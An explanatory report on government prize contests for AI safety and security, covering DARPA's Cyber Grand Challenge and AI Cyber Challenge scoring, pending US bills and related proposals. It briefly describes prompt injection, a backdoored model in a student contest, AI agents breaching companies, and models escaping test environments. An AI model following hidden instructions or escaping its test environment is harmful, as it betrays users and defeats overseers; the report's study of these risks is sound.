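# Government Grand Challenges for AI Safety and Security Research

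## What is a government grand challenge, and why propose one for AI safety?

A government grand challenge is a public contest in which an agency sets a hard technical goal, tests every entry the same way and pays the teams that do best. The best-known examples come from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, which has used them for self-driving vehicles and automated computer security. Since 2023, legislators, agencies and researchers have proposed similar contests to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe, make them hard to attack, or use AI to repair other software.

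DARPA's 2004 vehicle race had all the parts in a simple form. The goal was a self-driving ground vehicle, the test was a 142-mile desert course, the scoring rule was the fastest time under ten hours, and the payment was $1 million. No vehicle finished and DARPA did not award the prize, according to *Federal Prize Competitions*, a 2020 Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators. A year later, DARPA doubled the prize and five teams completed the course.

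A grand challenge differs from other ways of funding or encouraging research because it combines a stated goal, a common test, a scoring rule and a payment for results. Under a grant or a contract, according to GSA's *Prize competitions*, a guide from the US General Services Administration, the agency chooses one organisation beforehand and pays it as the work goes on; a contract usually adds detailed instructions. This is push funding, which is paid before anyone knows the result. A prize is pull funding, which is promised for a specified result. A bug bounty, in which the owner of a system offers to pay anyone who reports a flaw in it, is also pull funding, but it has no common test or ranking, and the owner pays for each report separately. A benchmark has a common test and a scoring rule but no payment. Benchmarks can still advance a field. At CASP, a recurring test of protein-structure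 prediction that began in 1994 and offers no cash prize, DeepMind's AlphaFold showed how far machine learning had come.

US law is looser than this definition. A 2010 act gave every federal agency the power to run prize competitions, which can be contests for ideas as well as for working machines. *Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted 814 federal competitions between 2010 and 2020, with about $243 million in prizes. Of these, 71 concerned AI, with about $21 million. The count is a sample because the government's archive is incomplete, but the prizes were clearly small. They came to about 0.02 per cent of federal research and development spending over the period, and the average contest offered some $300,000. Many contests were very different from a desert race. The study lists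 202 with a goal of gathering ideas and 182 with a creative, design or multimedia goal.

CSET later counted 27 AI and cybersecurity contests in 2024, worth about $36 million, compared with 17 worth $5.8 million in 2020. This comparison probably overstates the growth, because the 2020 figures match the earlier tally, which covered only AI contests.

### The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

The direct ancestor of the AI contests is DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2013 to 2016. (DARPA (2023) announced its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran until 2025.) DARPA wanted machines, which it called cyber reasoning systems, that could find a flaw in an unfamiliar program, prove the flaw was real and repair it without human help. More than 100 teams applied, some at their own expense and some with DARPA seed money, so the contest mixed push and pull funding from the start. In a 24-hour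 qualifying round, the machines had 131 programs to analyse. Seven teams qualified, and each received $750,000 to build a machine for the final.

The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines played 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, according to the log in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event. Their builders could watch but not intervene. The machines ran on DECREE, a custom operating system that DARPA (2014) described as incompatible with any other software in the world, so that contestants could experiment with attacks safely. Programmers had written new software for it containing planted flaws, which the organisers knew about in advance. For each flaw, the programmer also had to supply a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw, for instance causing the program to crash.

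Human judges could not have kept up with the volume of entries, so the organisers relied on automatic checks, programs that decide whether an entry has met the goal. The designers of the scoring, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe the difficulty they began with: a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. If the rule had counted only blocked attacks, a team could have won by switching its services off. They chose instead to multiply three numbers for each service in each round:

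*score = availability × security × evaluation*

Availability ran from 0 to 1. It fell if a repaired program failed its functional tests, or if it used noticeably more time or memory than the original. Security was 2 if no rival broke the service in that round and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose towards 2 with the share of rivals whose copies the team broke. The three terms were multiplied, so zero availability made the whole score zero. The organisers set availability to zero for the round in which a machine swapped in a repaired program.

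This penalty for interrupting service made repairs risky. A machine with no attack of its own earned 1 point a round on a service that a rival was breaking. If it repaired the service successfully, it lost that point for one round but earned 2 points a round afterwards, so it made up the loss within two rounds. On a service that nobody had broken, the same repair lost 2 points and gained nothing unless an attack came later. The machines broke only 20 of the 82 services, and several teams lost points by repairing the others as a precaution.

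DARPA awarded the $2 million first prize to Mayhem, a machine built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, $1 million to the runner-up, Xandra, and $750,000 to Mechanical Phish (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem then entered the DEF CON conference's tournament for human hackers and finished last of 15, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. The Defense Department still bought it. Crawford and Wulkan, citing the company's website, report an $8 million contract to bring Mayhem to production and a $45 million contract in 2020 to deploy it on military networks.

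DARPA also published the score data. In *The Only Winning Move*, the pseudonymous analyst fuzyll (2016) used them to calculate that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, compared with 270,042 for Mayhem and 254,452 for Mechanical Phish. That score could have earned third place and $750,000. However, fuzyll had not audited the official scores, and some attacks that failed against patched rivals might have worked against an idle machine.

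An idle machine had a chance in the final because the scoring changed after the qualifier. In the qualifier, the organisers launched their own attacks at every entry, and a team that returned the programs unchanged scored zero. In the final, they counted only the rivals' attacks, because the machines would be altering their programs during the contest and the prepared attacks would probably stop working. fuzyll does not blame the design and takes the result as a sign of how hard the task was. I think most readers would agree that this is fair to the machines, but the ranking still looks fragile.

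 Price and colleagues concede that keeping their own attacks in the final might have shown the machines' patching to better effect.

Teams found other ways round the rule. The organisers penalised extra memory and processing time to encourage repairs aimed at the particular flaw rather than generic defences. Because the test programs were tiny, even small changes would have looked proportionally large, so the organisers had padded the programs with useless data and computation. Teams stripped out this padding to make room for generic defences.

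### Safety, security and assurance

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, error or the pursuit of unintended goals. If a chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, that is a safety failure, even if nobody attacked the system.

AI security is work to protect AI systems from attack, manipulation and theft. The usual example is prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in a web page and an AI assistant reading the page for its user follows them instead of doing the user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that current defences try to separate instructions from data in a technology that does not inherently distinguish between them.

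Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, would reserve "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack, whereas the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also counts malicious use as a safety issue. The two can overlap in practice. For example, a chatbot may give bad advice because an attacker has given it a hidden instruction.

Assurance is evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate trustworthiness, and notes that developers, customers or outside firms may do the work. In February 2026, for example, the AI developer Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, automating research and development. The evaluation group METR's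 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is a judgement about the evidence, so the risk could still be low.

Red teaming is one way to gather such evidence. People attack a system on its owner's or an evaluator's behalf to find its weaknesses. Price and colleagues did this to their own scoring rule. They imagined a team registering sham rivals whose attacks it already knew how to block, and they changed the rule so that the trick would not benefit the team. Formal verification instead uses mathematical proof, checked by a computer, to show that a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case that the specification describes. But somebody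 has to write the specification, and "gives sound medical advice" is far too imprecise to serve as one.

Proposals for AI challenges often mix three aims. The first, and the closest to the 2016 contest, is to use AI to secure ordinary software such as web servers. The second is to secure AI systems themselves against attack. HackML, a student contest held in 2020 with $2,250 in prize money, did this on a small scale. Its organisers supplied a model with a backdoor, which made it misbehave on certain inputs, and asked entrants to remove the bad behaviour. The third is to make AI systems behave as intended, which is a wider aim because they can fail without an attacker. Success at one aim does not carry over to the others, so a tool that patches web servers very well may still follow an instruction hidden in the code it is reading.

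Crawford and Wulkan's 2021 recommendations, an early call for federal contests on AI safety and security, trust and explainability, and AI for cybersecurity, include all three aims. They suggested that an agency let outsiders look for flaws in a copy of a federal AI system, much as the Air Force let hackers attack a satellite in 2020. For cybersecurity, they proposed a sequel to the 2016 challenge in which software agents would defend a simulated network and face human opponents in the final round.

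### The case for a contest

Advocates of prizes mainly argue that the government pays only for success, that people it has never heard of can enter, and that the contest leaves behind a public measure of how good the technology is. The Cyber Grand Challenge gives each claim some support. A two-person team from the University of Idaho reached the final alongside a machine from the defence contractor Raytheon. The published data let an outsider recalculate the scores and find the idle-machine problem, which would have been much harder to spot in a contractor's private report. The claim that the government pays only for success needs more qualification. The prizes in the final came to nearly $4 million, but Communications of the ACM put the budget at $55 million, and the agency had to pay for the arena whether or not anyone built a good machine.

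There is little evidence that contests work better than the alternatives. The Congressional Research Service found in 2020 that evaluators had systematically studied only a few contests, and it listed as an open question whether the winning technology would have appeared anyway. Whether a prize works better than a grant also depends on who can afford to work unpaid.

The case for a grand challenge depends on the organisers being able to recognise success. Crawford and Wulkan expect more from contests with a defined problem, transparent rules and a clear means of identifying the winner, and CSET's later article recommends prizes for "specific, measurable, or solvable challenges". Judges can see whether a vehicle crosses a finish line, but trust in an AI system has no comparable event to observe. Crawford and Wulkan call measurements of trust "somewhat abstract" and suggest that agencies might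 ask for white papers before anyone builds a tool. One contest on trust between people and AI, backed by the Air Force's research laboratory, had already taken this approach. It paid $10,000 for a successful proposal, $15,000 after the team had justified its effort and $50,000 at the end of an evaluation period, an arrangement that Crawford and Wulkan call a preliminary grant.

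## Who has proposed such challenges since 2023, and what became of the proposals?

Proposals for contests on the safety of AI itself have made much less progress than DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which used AI to repair ordinary software. Two Senate bills that would allow such contests were still in committee in mid-2026, and it is unclear whether anyone has held the AI-testing hackathon that the White House recommended in 2025.

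### The AI Grand Challenges Act

In May 2024, U.S. Senators Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced the *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2024*, which would have put the National Science Foundation (NSF) in charge of a series of AI contests. The bill failed to advance in either chamber, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI*. On 9 February 2026, the same senators introduced the *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (S. 3809). Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the House version, H.R. 7434.

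NSF would have a year to set up prizes for "specific, well-defined, and measurable" challenges in one or more of 16 categories. Most of the categories are uses for AI, such as farming, energy and materials science. The last is for problems with AI itself. It lists robustness (whether a system keeps working in unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability (whether people can work out how it reaches its outputs), explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, content provenance and bias mitigation. Cybersecurity and national security are separate categories, so a contest on AI security could also fit under either of those.

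For each challenge, the bill would require NSF to publish a problem statement, targets, success metrics and a procedure for checking entries, and it leaves the content of all these to NSF. That is reasonable up to a point, since even the specialists who designed the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge had to change their scoring between the qualifier and the final. But the bill therefore sets no safety goal and mentions "safety" only as a word in a list.

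Each winner would receive at least $1 million, more than three times the total prize money that the average federal contest offered between 2010 and 2020. NSF could award more than $50 million if it met the conditions in existing prize law. The bill appropriates no money, but NSF "may request and accept funds" from other agencies, state and local governments, companies and non-profit organisations. The bill bars NSF from considering this support when choosing winners, but not when choosing problems. An AI company could therefore choose to fund a contest on a problem that suits it rather than one that might embarrass it.

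The only contest that NSF would have to hold is on cancer. NSF would have a year to establish at least one such contest, with at least $10 million for each winner. The aim is to increase the total quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) of people who have cancer or are likely to get it. NSF could comply with the act without ever running a contest on AI safety. Since the act has no budget, the cancer prize would probably also have first claim on any money NSF raised.

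The selection rule also works against safety. An official choosing measurable challenges that are "ambitious but achievable" will find it easier to defend a contest on crop yields than one on interpretability, which has no agreed measure of success. The cancer contest would also be hard to measure, because judges cannot wait decades to count life years and would have to score something they can observe sooner, such as how early a tool detects a tumour. But the cancer clause at least specifies the quantity a winner should increase, which the safety category does not.

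The sponsors have mostly presented the act as a way to encourage the use of AI. The press release from Sen. Booker's office lists two problems specific to AI systems, bias mitigation and content provenance. The office's one-page summary, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), adds explainability. Neither document mentions safety or robustness by name, although Lieu hopes for "strong safeguards". The press release cites three precedents: the eighteenth-century search for a way to measure longitude at sea, early aviation and self-driving vehicles. In each, judges could measure a position, a distance or a time.

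The 2024 and 2026 texts are nearly the same, but one change could matter for safety. The 2024 version required NSF to consult DARPA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, about which challenges to choose. The 2026 U.S. Senate text requires NSF to consult only the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and makes consulting the others optional, although the sponsors' summary still describes all of these consultations as required. NSF may need the help, since it does not appear in CSET's table of the agencies that sponsored AI and cybersecurity contests in 2024.

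As of June, AIP's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, listed no action on the 2026 Senate bill since its introduction. AIP's page for the House version listed none as of May. NSF does not strictly need the act, because the 2010 prize law already lets it run contests. The act would add an instruction to run them, a deadline and a minimum payment.

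### A broader bill with more on safety

Senators Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952; U.S. Senate, 2026) on 26 February. It covers standards, data and international cooperation as well as prizes. An earlier version, which already included a section on grand challenges, got further in the Senate than the AI Grand Challenges Act. A committee had reported it to the full chamber by December 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024).

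The bill covers AI safety in more detail than the AI Grand Challenges Act does. It lists 14 possible priorities for contests, including "safety and controls" for AI applications, ways to prevent malicious use, mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings), and research on control, steerability and robustness against foreign adversaries. Other priorities include ship propulsion, fentanyl detection and modernising obsolete government code. The last has a similar aim to the Great Refactor, a separate proposal to get insecure software rewritten in safer languages.

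Almost every step in the bill is optional, however. The White House science office "may" establish a prize programme, and its list "may" include the safety topics. If Congress appropriates money, the Commerce and Transportation departments and NSF may hold contests, buy solutions through a challenge, or choose another kind of research investment, so an agency could make interpretability a priority and fund it entirely through grants. The bill sets no minimum prize. As in the AI Grand Challenges Act, officials would have to publish targets and metrics later.

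Agencies would also have to ensure that each contest benefits American industry and improves economic competitiveness. They could argue that trustworthy products sell better. A contest that exposed serious weaknesses in American models would be harder to justify on those grounds.

The most useful provision for judging prizes may be a study of federal contests. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have a year to examine whether the technology would have appeared anyway, whether the contests were cost-effective, and whether a grant or contract would have produced something similar. The Congressional Research Service found little systematic evidence on such questions in 2020.

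The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* was still in committee in July, according to the legislative tracker PolicySoup (2026). Sen. Young's office (2026) emphasizes quantum computing, microelectronics, manufacturing, ships and border security in its description of the contests, and does not mention safety. Rep. Obernolte has since included a prize in a bill of his own, *The Great American AI Act* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026). The discussion draft from June lists a forecasting competition among its measures for workers.

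### The White House hackathon

In July 2025 the Trump administration recommended a hackathon to test AI systems, in the national strategy reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The defence, energy and homeland security departments would organise it with NSF, universities and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They would invite top talent from American universities to test how transparent and effective AI systems are, how well people can control their use, and whether they have security flaws.

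This proposal is a single sentence in a long plan, with no prize, date or scoring rule. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* treats it as a way to crowdsource vulnerability testing. That is probably the easiest part to organise, because teams can report vulnerabilities and officials can confirm them. It is much less clear how a team would show that a model was or was not transparent.

The same passage of the plan recommends a development programme led by DARPA for the harder research on interpretability, control and robustness. That recommendation does not mention a contest. The division makes some sense, because outsiders can look for flaws over a weekend, while finding a new way to understand models might take years of paid work.

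Agencies have carried out other parts of the plan. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, an audit of the administration's progress, reports that NSF has given more than 600 research teams access to computing and other AI resources, and it describes model evaluation as even further along. It is unclear whether the agencies ever held the hackathon.

### What the Federation of American Scientists and CSET asked for

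A month before the Action Plan, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, published a memo that favoured other kinds of funding. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, named three neglected problems: unexpected behaviour in large models, the security of AI hardware and data centres, and the interactions of many AI agents. Kraprayoon argues that companies fix failures that drive away customers but invest too little in research with no immediate commercial return.

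The central recommendation was a research consortium under DARPA and NSF. Companies would supply computing time and access to their models in return for a share of the rights to the results. A prize alone would not give outside teams the access they need to study the inner workings of a model that its developer keeps private.

Kraprayoon would choose the funding method by the maturity of the technology. Fundamental research would get small, fast grants. A fellowship for early-career researchers, some of whom would administer these grants, would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants. For work with clear technical milestones, the government could use an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a product that meets a stated standard. Kraprayoon gives the example of a secure computing environment for training large models but does not specify how secure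 it would have to be. Most of the plan is push funding, which pays for research up front, and prize authority is only one of several flexible tools it includes.

CSET argued more directly for prizes, as a supplement to ordinary research funding. Its researchers pointed out that a contest need not be expensive. In 2020 the General Services Administration offered $20,000 for software that could find unfavourable terms in licence agreements, and was able to license the three winning tools. A contest can also lead to a larger contract. Winners in one Army contest series can receive small-business research contracts, and one recent winner, Protopia AI, had developed data protections for generative AI.

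Ali Crawford of CSET, co-author of the 2021 study of federal contests, endorsed the AI Grand Challenges Act in the sponsors' press release and called prizes "an underutilized tool". Civilian agencies in particular appear to have used them little, according to CSET's figures. Of the $36 million that federal AI and cybersecurity contests offered in 2024, almost $33 million came from the Defense Department and $17,500 from NIST, which held one contest.

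The CSET researchers also claim that prize competitions rarely fail, because even a contest without a winner establishes a benchmark. This was true of the 2004 desert race, where everyone could see how far the vehicles got. The argument is less convincing for AI safety, because a contest with a poor test could produce a winner and a benchmark but still reveal very little about whether the winning system is safe.

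### Other countries, and the aftermath of July 2026

Governments elsewhere have also held AI contests and hackathons, mostly for purposes other than AI safety. CSET describes a Japanese challenge to build domestic AI models, South Korean plans for a global contest to attract talent, and a large network of state-run hacking competitions in China. British government departments held a series of hackathons in which they used frontier models, the most capable available, to search for vulnerabilities. Muncaster reported in June 2026 that they had found more than 400 (*UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*). Because AI was the tool in these events, the vulnerabilities are not evidence about the safety of the models. The closest British counterpart to a safety challenge is probably the Scaling Trust Arena, from the research funding agency ARIA.

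In July 2026, AI agents breached several companies, and the US government responded with testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework within weeks. NIST had meanwhile announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data should make it harder for developers to train models on the test. The platform resembles a benchmark more than a grand challenge.

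In October, Cantwell and Rounds, who had each co-sponsored one of the grand challenge bills, wrote to the administration about AI safety. In *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, Johnson (2026) reports that they requested more rigorous tests for security threats and for models escaping their test environments, new safety standards, and more use of AI for defence.

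Some essays in 2026 made a general case for pull funding, but no government appears to have proposed a new grand challenge for AI safety after the July breaches or during the autumn debate about slowing AI development. This may be partly because grand challenges can take years (the Cyber Grand Challenge took three), and officials in the summer of 2026 were worried about models that companies had already built.

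### The biothreat-detection prize

That September, the Department of Homeland Security did open one AI contest, Ready, Set…ID the Biothreat, with prizes of up to $999,990. Entrants had to write software that could find dangerous organisms in metagenomic data, the mixed genetic sequences of everything in an environmental sample. The software also had to explain each result and give a confidence level for it. The department planned to evaluate written proposals, then prototypes, and finally to run a blinded validation, in which entrants normally do not know the right answers for the test samples (Camden, 2026, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*). Entries closed on 14 October.

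The department did not need either Senate bill to do this. It had a narrow question and could check the answers, because a test sample either contains a particular pathogen or does not. Judging whether an explanation would help an emergency team is harder, but the contest does not depend on that alone. The prize concerns biosecurity, and software that detected every pathogen could still be easy to attack or manipulate.

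### How the proposals compare

| Proposal and sponsor | Problem | Money | Test of success | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Grand Challenges Act (2024 and 2026): Booker, Rounds, Heinrich; Lieu and Obernolte in 2026 | 16 categories, one of which includes AI safety | At least $1m per winner, or $10m for cancer; no appropriation | NSF to publish metrics later | 2024 version failed; no committee action by mid-2026 |
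| Future of AI Innovation Act (2024 and 2026): Young, Cantwell and others in 2026 | 14 optional priorities, including control, interpretability and misuse | No set amount; depends on appropriations | White House science office to publish metrics later | In committee as of July 2026 |
| AI Action Plan hackathon (2025): White House | Transparency, effectiveness, use control, vulnerabilities | None specified | None specified | Unclear whether held |
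| Federation of American Scientists memo (2025): Kraprayoon | Model behaviour, infrastructure security, groups of agents | About $40m a year for the fellowship and its grants | Milestones for mature technologies only | Recommendation |
| Case for federal prizes: CSET | AI and cybersecurity in general | No set amount | Depends on the contest | Recommendation |
| Biothreat prize (2026): Department of Homeland Security | Detecting pathogens in genetic data | Up to $999,990 | Blinded validation | Launched; entries closed in October 2026 |

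None of the five proposals contains a measurable safety goal. Four name subjects within AI safety or security, and CSET's article makes a general case for prizes without choosing a subject. The contest that opened has a defined test, but it concerns biological threats.

A measurable safety goal would have to be far more exact. An agency might, for example, ask for an email assistant that obeys fewer than one in a thousand hidden instructions from attackers who have studied it, while still completing nearly all of its users' legitimate requests. The second condition serves the same purpose as the availability score in 2016, since an assistant could meet the first condition by refusing every request.

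The missing goals alone don't explain the lack of contests. Most bills in Congress never become law, and the cancer prize is stuck in the same committee as the safety category even though it has a stated measure and a $10 million minimum.

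## How did the AI Cyber Challenge pick a winner, and what did it show?

The AI Cyber Challenge ranked seven automated systems by the points they earned for finding and repairing flaws in real software. Programs could check nearly all of their submissions. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored almost 80 per cent more than the runner-up, mostly because its system kept running throughout the final while several rival systems broke down.

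DARPA ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They had access to the organisers' database and all seven finalists' code. Members of Team Atlanta led the study, with co-authors from two rival teams and from Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest for DARPA.

Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. The scored round opened in late June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours, and the teams could not access their own machines during that time. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on large language models. DARPA announced the winner at the DEF CON hacking conference in August.

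### One challenge, from code change to linked findings

FreeRDP, a free program for controlling a distant computer over a network, was one of the 24 open-source projects in the scored challenges. In one challenge, the organisers sent each team FreeRDP's roughly 457,000 lines of code and a proposed change of 373 lines in ten files. The change contained a planted heap buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. The teams' cyber reasoning systems had six hours to find and fix it.

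Of the 48 scored challenges, 32 were changes of this kind. The other 16 were entire codebases, like those a developer might be about to release, and the systems had twelve hours for each codebase.

The standard way to search for such a flaw is fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on slightly altered inputs, keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code, and alters it further. Most programs are too large to test in one piece, so fuzzing needs a harness, a small program that passes a string of bytes to one part of the software. FreeRDP came with seven harnesses.

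Fuzzing works much better with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks compiled into the program that stops it with an error report as soon as it does something forbidden. Without one, a program might overrun a block of memory and carry on unnoticed. Different sanitizers catch different mistakes. One planted flaw in the video decoder dav1d was an arithmetic overflow that the usual memory sanitizer does not detect, and only Trail of Bits, a New York security company, handled it correctly.

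Ordinary fuzzing failed to find the FreeRDP flaw when Zhang and colleagues later tried it three times, for up to six hours on 16 processor cores. Some of the contest systems did find it. They could use a language model to read the changed lines, identify the dangerous code and construct an input to target it. The models usually wrote a short Python script to produce the input, because writing raw bytes is awkward.

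A system that found the flaw then submitted a proof of vulnerability, consisting of the input and the names of the harness and sanitizer to use. The organisers ran the input and accepted the proof if the program crashed reliably. If the task involved a code change, the crash also had to be impossible before the change, although an old flaw counted if the change had made it reachable.

The next step was to patch the flaw. For FreeRDP, a natural repair was to check that the data would fit in the block of memory. The organisers applied each patch, rebuilt the program and ran its ordinary tests to make sure it still worked. After the deadline, they ran the known proofs of the flaw against the patched program. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) prohibited patches that altered the harness or the tests. It also prohibited crude repairs, such as stopping a program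 from releasing the same block of memory twice by deleting every instruction that releases memory.

During some challenges, the organisers also sent the systems a bug report from an outside source, in the format that code-scanning tools use. The report named a type of flaw and a place in the code but gave no proof. It could be false, though the FreeRDP report was correct. Each system had to judge whether the report was correct and explain why in writing, but the explanation did not affect the score. A system could also state that a particular proof, patch and report all concerned the same flaw, so that a maintainer would not have to work this out.

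All of this depended on DARPA's narrow definition of a flaw as one that "enables a harness-reachable crash". A missing password check would normally have earned nothing, because letting the wrong person in does not crash the program. A crash that no attacker could exploit earned as much as a dangerous one. The definition meant that the organisers did not need experts to argue about whether each finding was a real flaw, although they did audit the submissions after the round.

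### The scoring rule

Points reflected how much work a submission would save a software maintainer. A proof of vulnerability was worth 2 points, a patch 6 and a correct judgement of a report 1. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline, so the ranges were 1–2, 3–6 and 0.5–1. For proofs and patches, the multiplier for time was:

*time multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)*

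For a report, the clock started when the organisers sent it out.

Linked findings followed a different rule. A system that correctly linked a proof and a patch received a bonus of half their combined value. Including the outside report added 3 points if all three items matched, so a link could earn at most 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7 points. A wrong link subtracted points. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to 7, but in DARPA's published formula the 3 points for the report disappear if any pairing is wrong, so the largest possible loss would be 4.

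Suppose a system working on the FreeRDP challenge submitted a proof after an hour and a half and a patch after three, judged the outside report as soon as it arrived, and linked all three correctly before the deadline. The times are invented, but the values follow DARPA's rule.

| Submission | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability, 4.5 of 6 hours left | 2 × 0.875 | 1.75 |
| Patch, 3 of 6 hours left | 6 × 0.75 | 4.5 |
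| Judgement of the report, immediate | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Link between all three | 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) + 3 | 6.125 |
| Total before accuracy | | 13.375 |

DARPA then multiplied the total for the challenge by a number that depended on accuracy. If *r* is the share of the system's counted submissions that were accurate, the rule was:

*accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴*

With no mistakes, the system would keep all 13.375 points. If it made four failed submissions alongside its four good ones, *r* would be 0.5 and the system would lose about 6 per cent of its points, leaving 12.5. With twelve failures, *r* would be 0.25 and the system would lose 32 per cent, leaving 9.1.

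This rule was fairly lenient. Without the patch, the system in the example would have scored only 3.75 points: 1.75 for the proof, 1 for the judgement and 1 for linking them. A team that needed twelve failed attempts to produce the patch would still have more than doubled its score. The multiplier did penalise a team that sent many wrong or duplicate patches and gained nothing from them. Duplicate proofs carried no penalty. Neither did a patch that compiled but failed the program's ordinary tests, because human programmers also use failed tests to improve their patches.

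An idle machine, which might have come third in 2016, would have scored zero under this rule, because every point came from a submission.

### What the organisers changed between rounds

The semifinal, in August 2024, used stricter rules for patches. Under the draft rules that Trail of Bits described in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), a patch earned points only if it accompanied a proof and stopped that proof from working. This was a poor test of repair because a system that was good at patching but bad at finding flaws could not show its skill, and a system could pass by blocking one specific input without fixing the flaw.

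For the final, DARPA let teams submit patches without proof of the flaw, and it pooled the proofs that all the teams submitted. A patch now had to stop every known proof of a flaw, including the organisers' own. In an example from DARPA's guide, three teams submit four different proofs of the same flaw and the organisers have one more, so a patch has to stop all five. *AIxCC finals* (Trail of Bits, 2025) points out that a team could therefore lower its rivals' accuracy by submitting a proof that broke their patch.

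The new rule made a difference for shadowsocks-libev, a networking tool with five planted flaws that repeated the same mistake at different places in one long function. Three systems recognised the pattern and repaired it throughout, including instances for which they had no proof. Under the semifinal rule, they would have received no credit for fixing the unproven instances.

Patching without a proof was also risky. Only three finalists, Theori, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, designed their systems to do this, and they had the three lowest accuracy rates. This may be partly a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues trace most of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's errors to bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges, and consider poor removal of duplicates a likely cause.

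DARPA also added three unscored practice rounds to the schedule for the final, opening on 1 April, 6 May and 5 June 2025, with a separate set of challenges. Teams had to take part, and DARPA gave them the data from their runs so that they could fix their systems. The organisers needed the practice too, since they were now sending work to seven large systems that the teams had installed on their own cloud accounts. They had also switched to the standard format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, because adapting to each project separately had taken too much engineering work in the semifinal.

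The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws from scratch, using historical ones as inspiration. Putting old flaws back into the code is the easiest way to get realistic ones, but those flaws and their repairs may be in a language model's training data. A system could then look good because its model had memorised the answers.

A system could still find newly inserted flaws by comparing the challenge program with its public version. DARPA banned this, along with attempts to recognise the organisers' programming style, and restricted the systems' internet access. It relied on audits to enforce the bans because no simple program can tell whether a system found a flaw by understanding the code or by noticing a recent edit.

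Flaws written for a contest may also be easier to spot than natural ones. A few in the final were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking games, and the fix was to delete them. After the contest, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had to modify their systems to handle real flaws and produce reports that people could read.

### How many flaws did the systems find?

At the award ceremony, DARPA's programme manager Andrew Carney announced that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). The percentages appear in the slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA later reduced the total to 63, the number that Zhang and colleagues count in the 48 scored challenges. This raised the percentages to 86 and 68, though the numbers of flaws found and patched had not changed.

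The corrected announcement, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), has a smaller error. It gives 68 per cent as the share of identified flaws that teams patched. Teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68 per cent of all 63 planted flaws but about 80 per cent of the 54 they identified.

The headline totals also combine the results of seven systems, so they overstate what any one system is likely to achieve. Team Atlanta submitted 43 valid, distinct proofs and about 31 accepted patches, and these figures may include flaws that nobody had planted. A user would need to run several systems together to match the headline totals.

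In the semifinal, teams had found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37 per cent) and patched 15 (25 per cent). The average time to produce a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. The systems and the underlying models had certainly improved, but the change in scores is not a reliable measure of progress because the final had different software, larger budgets and fewer restrictions, and no longer required teams to prove a flaw before patching it.

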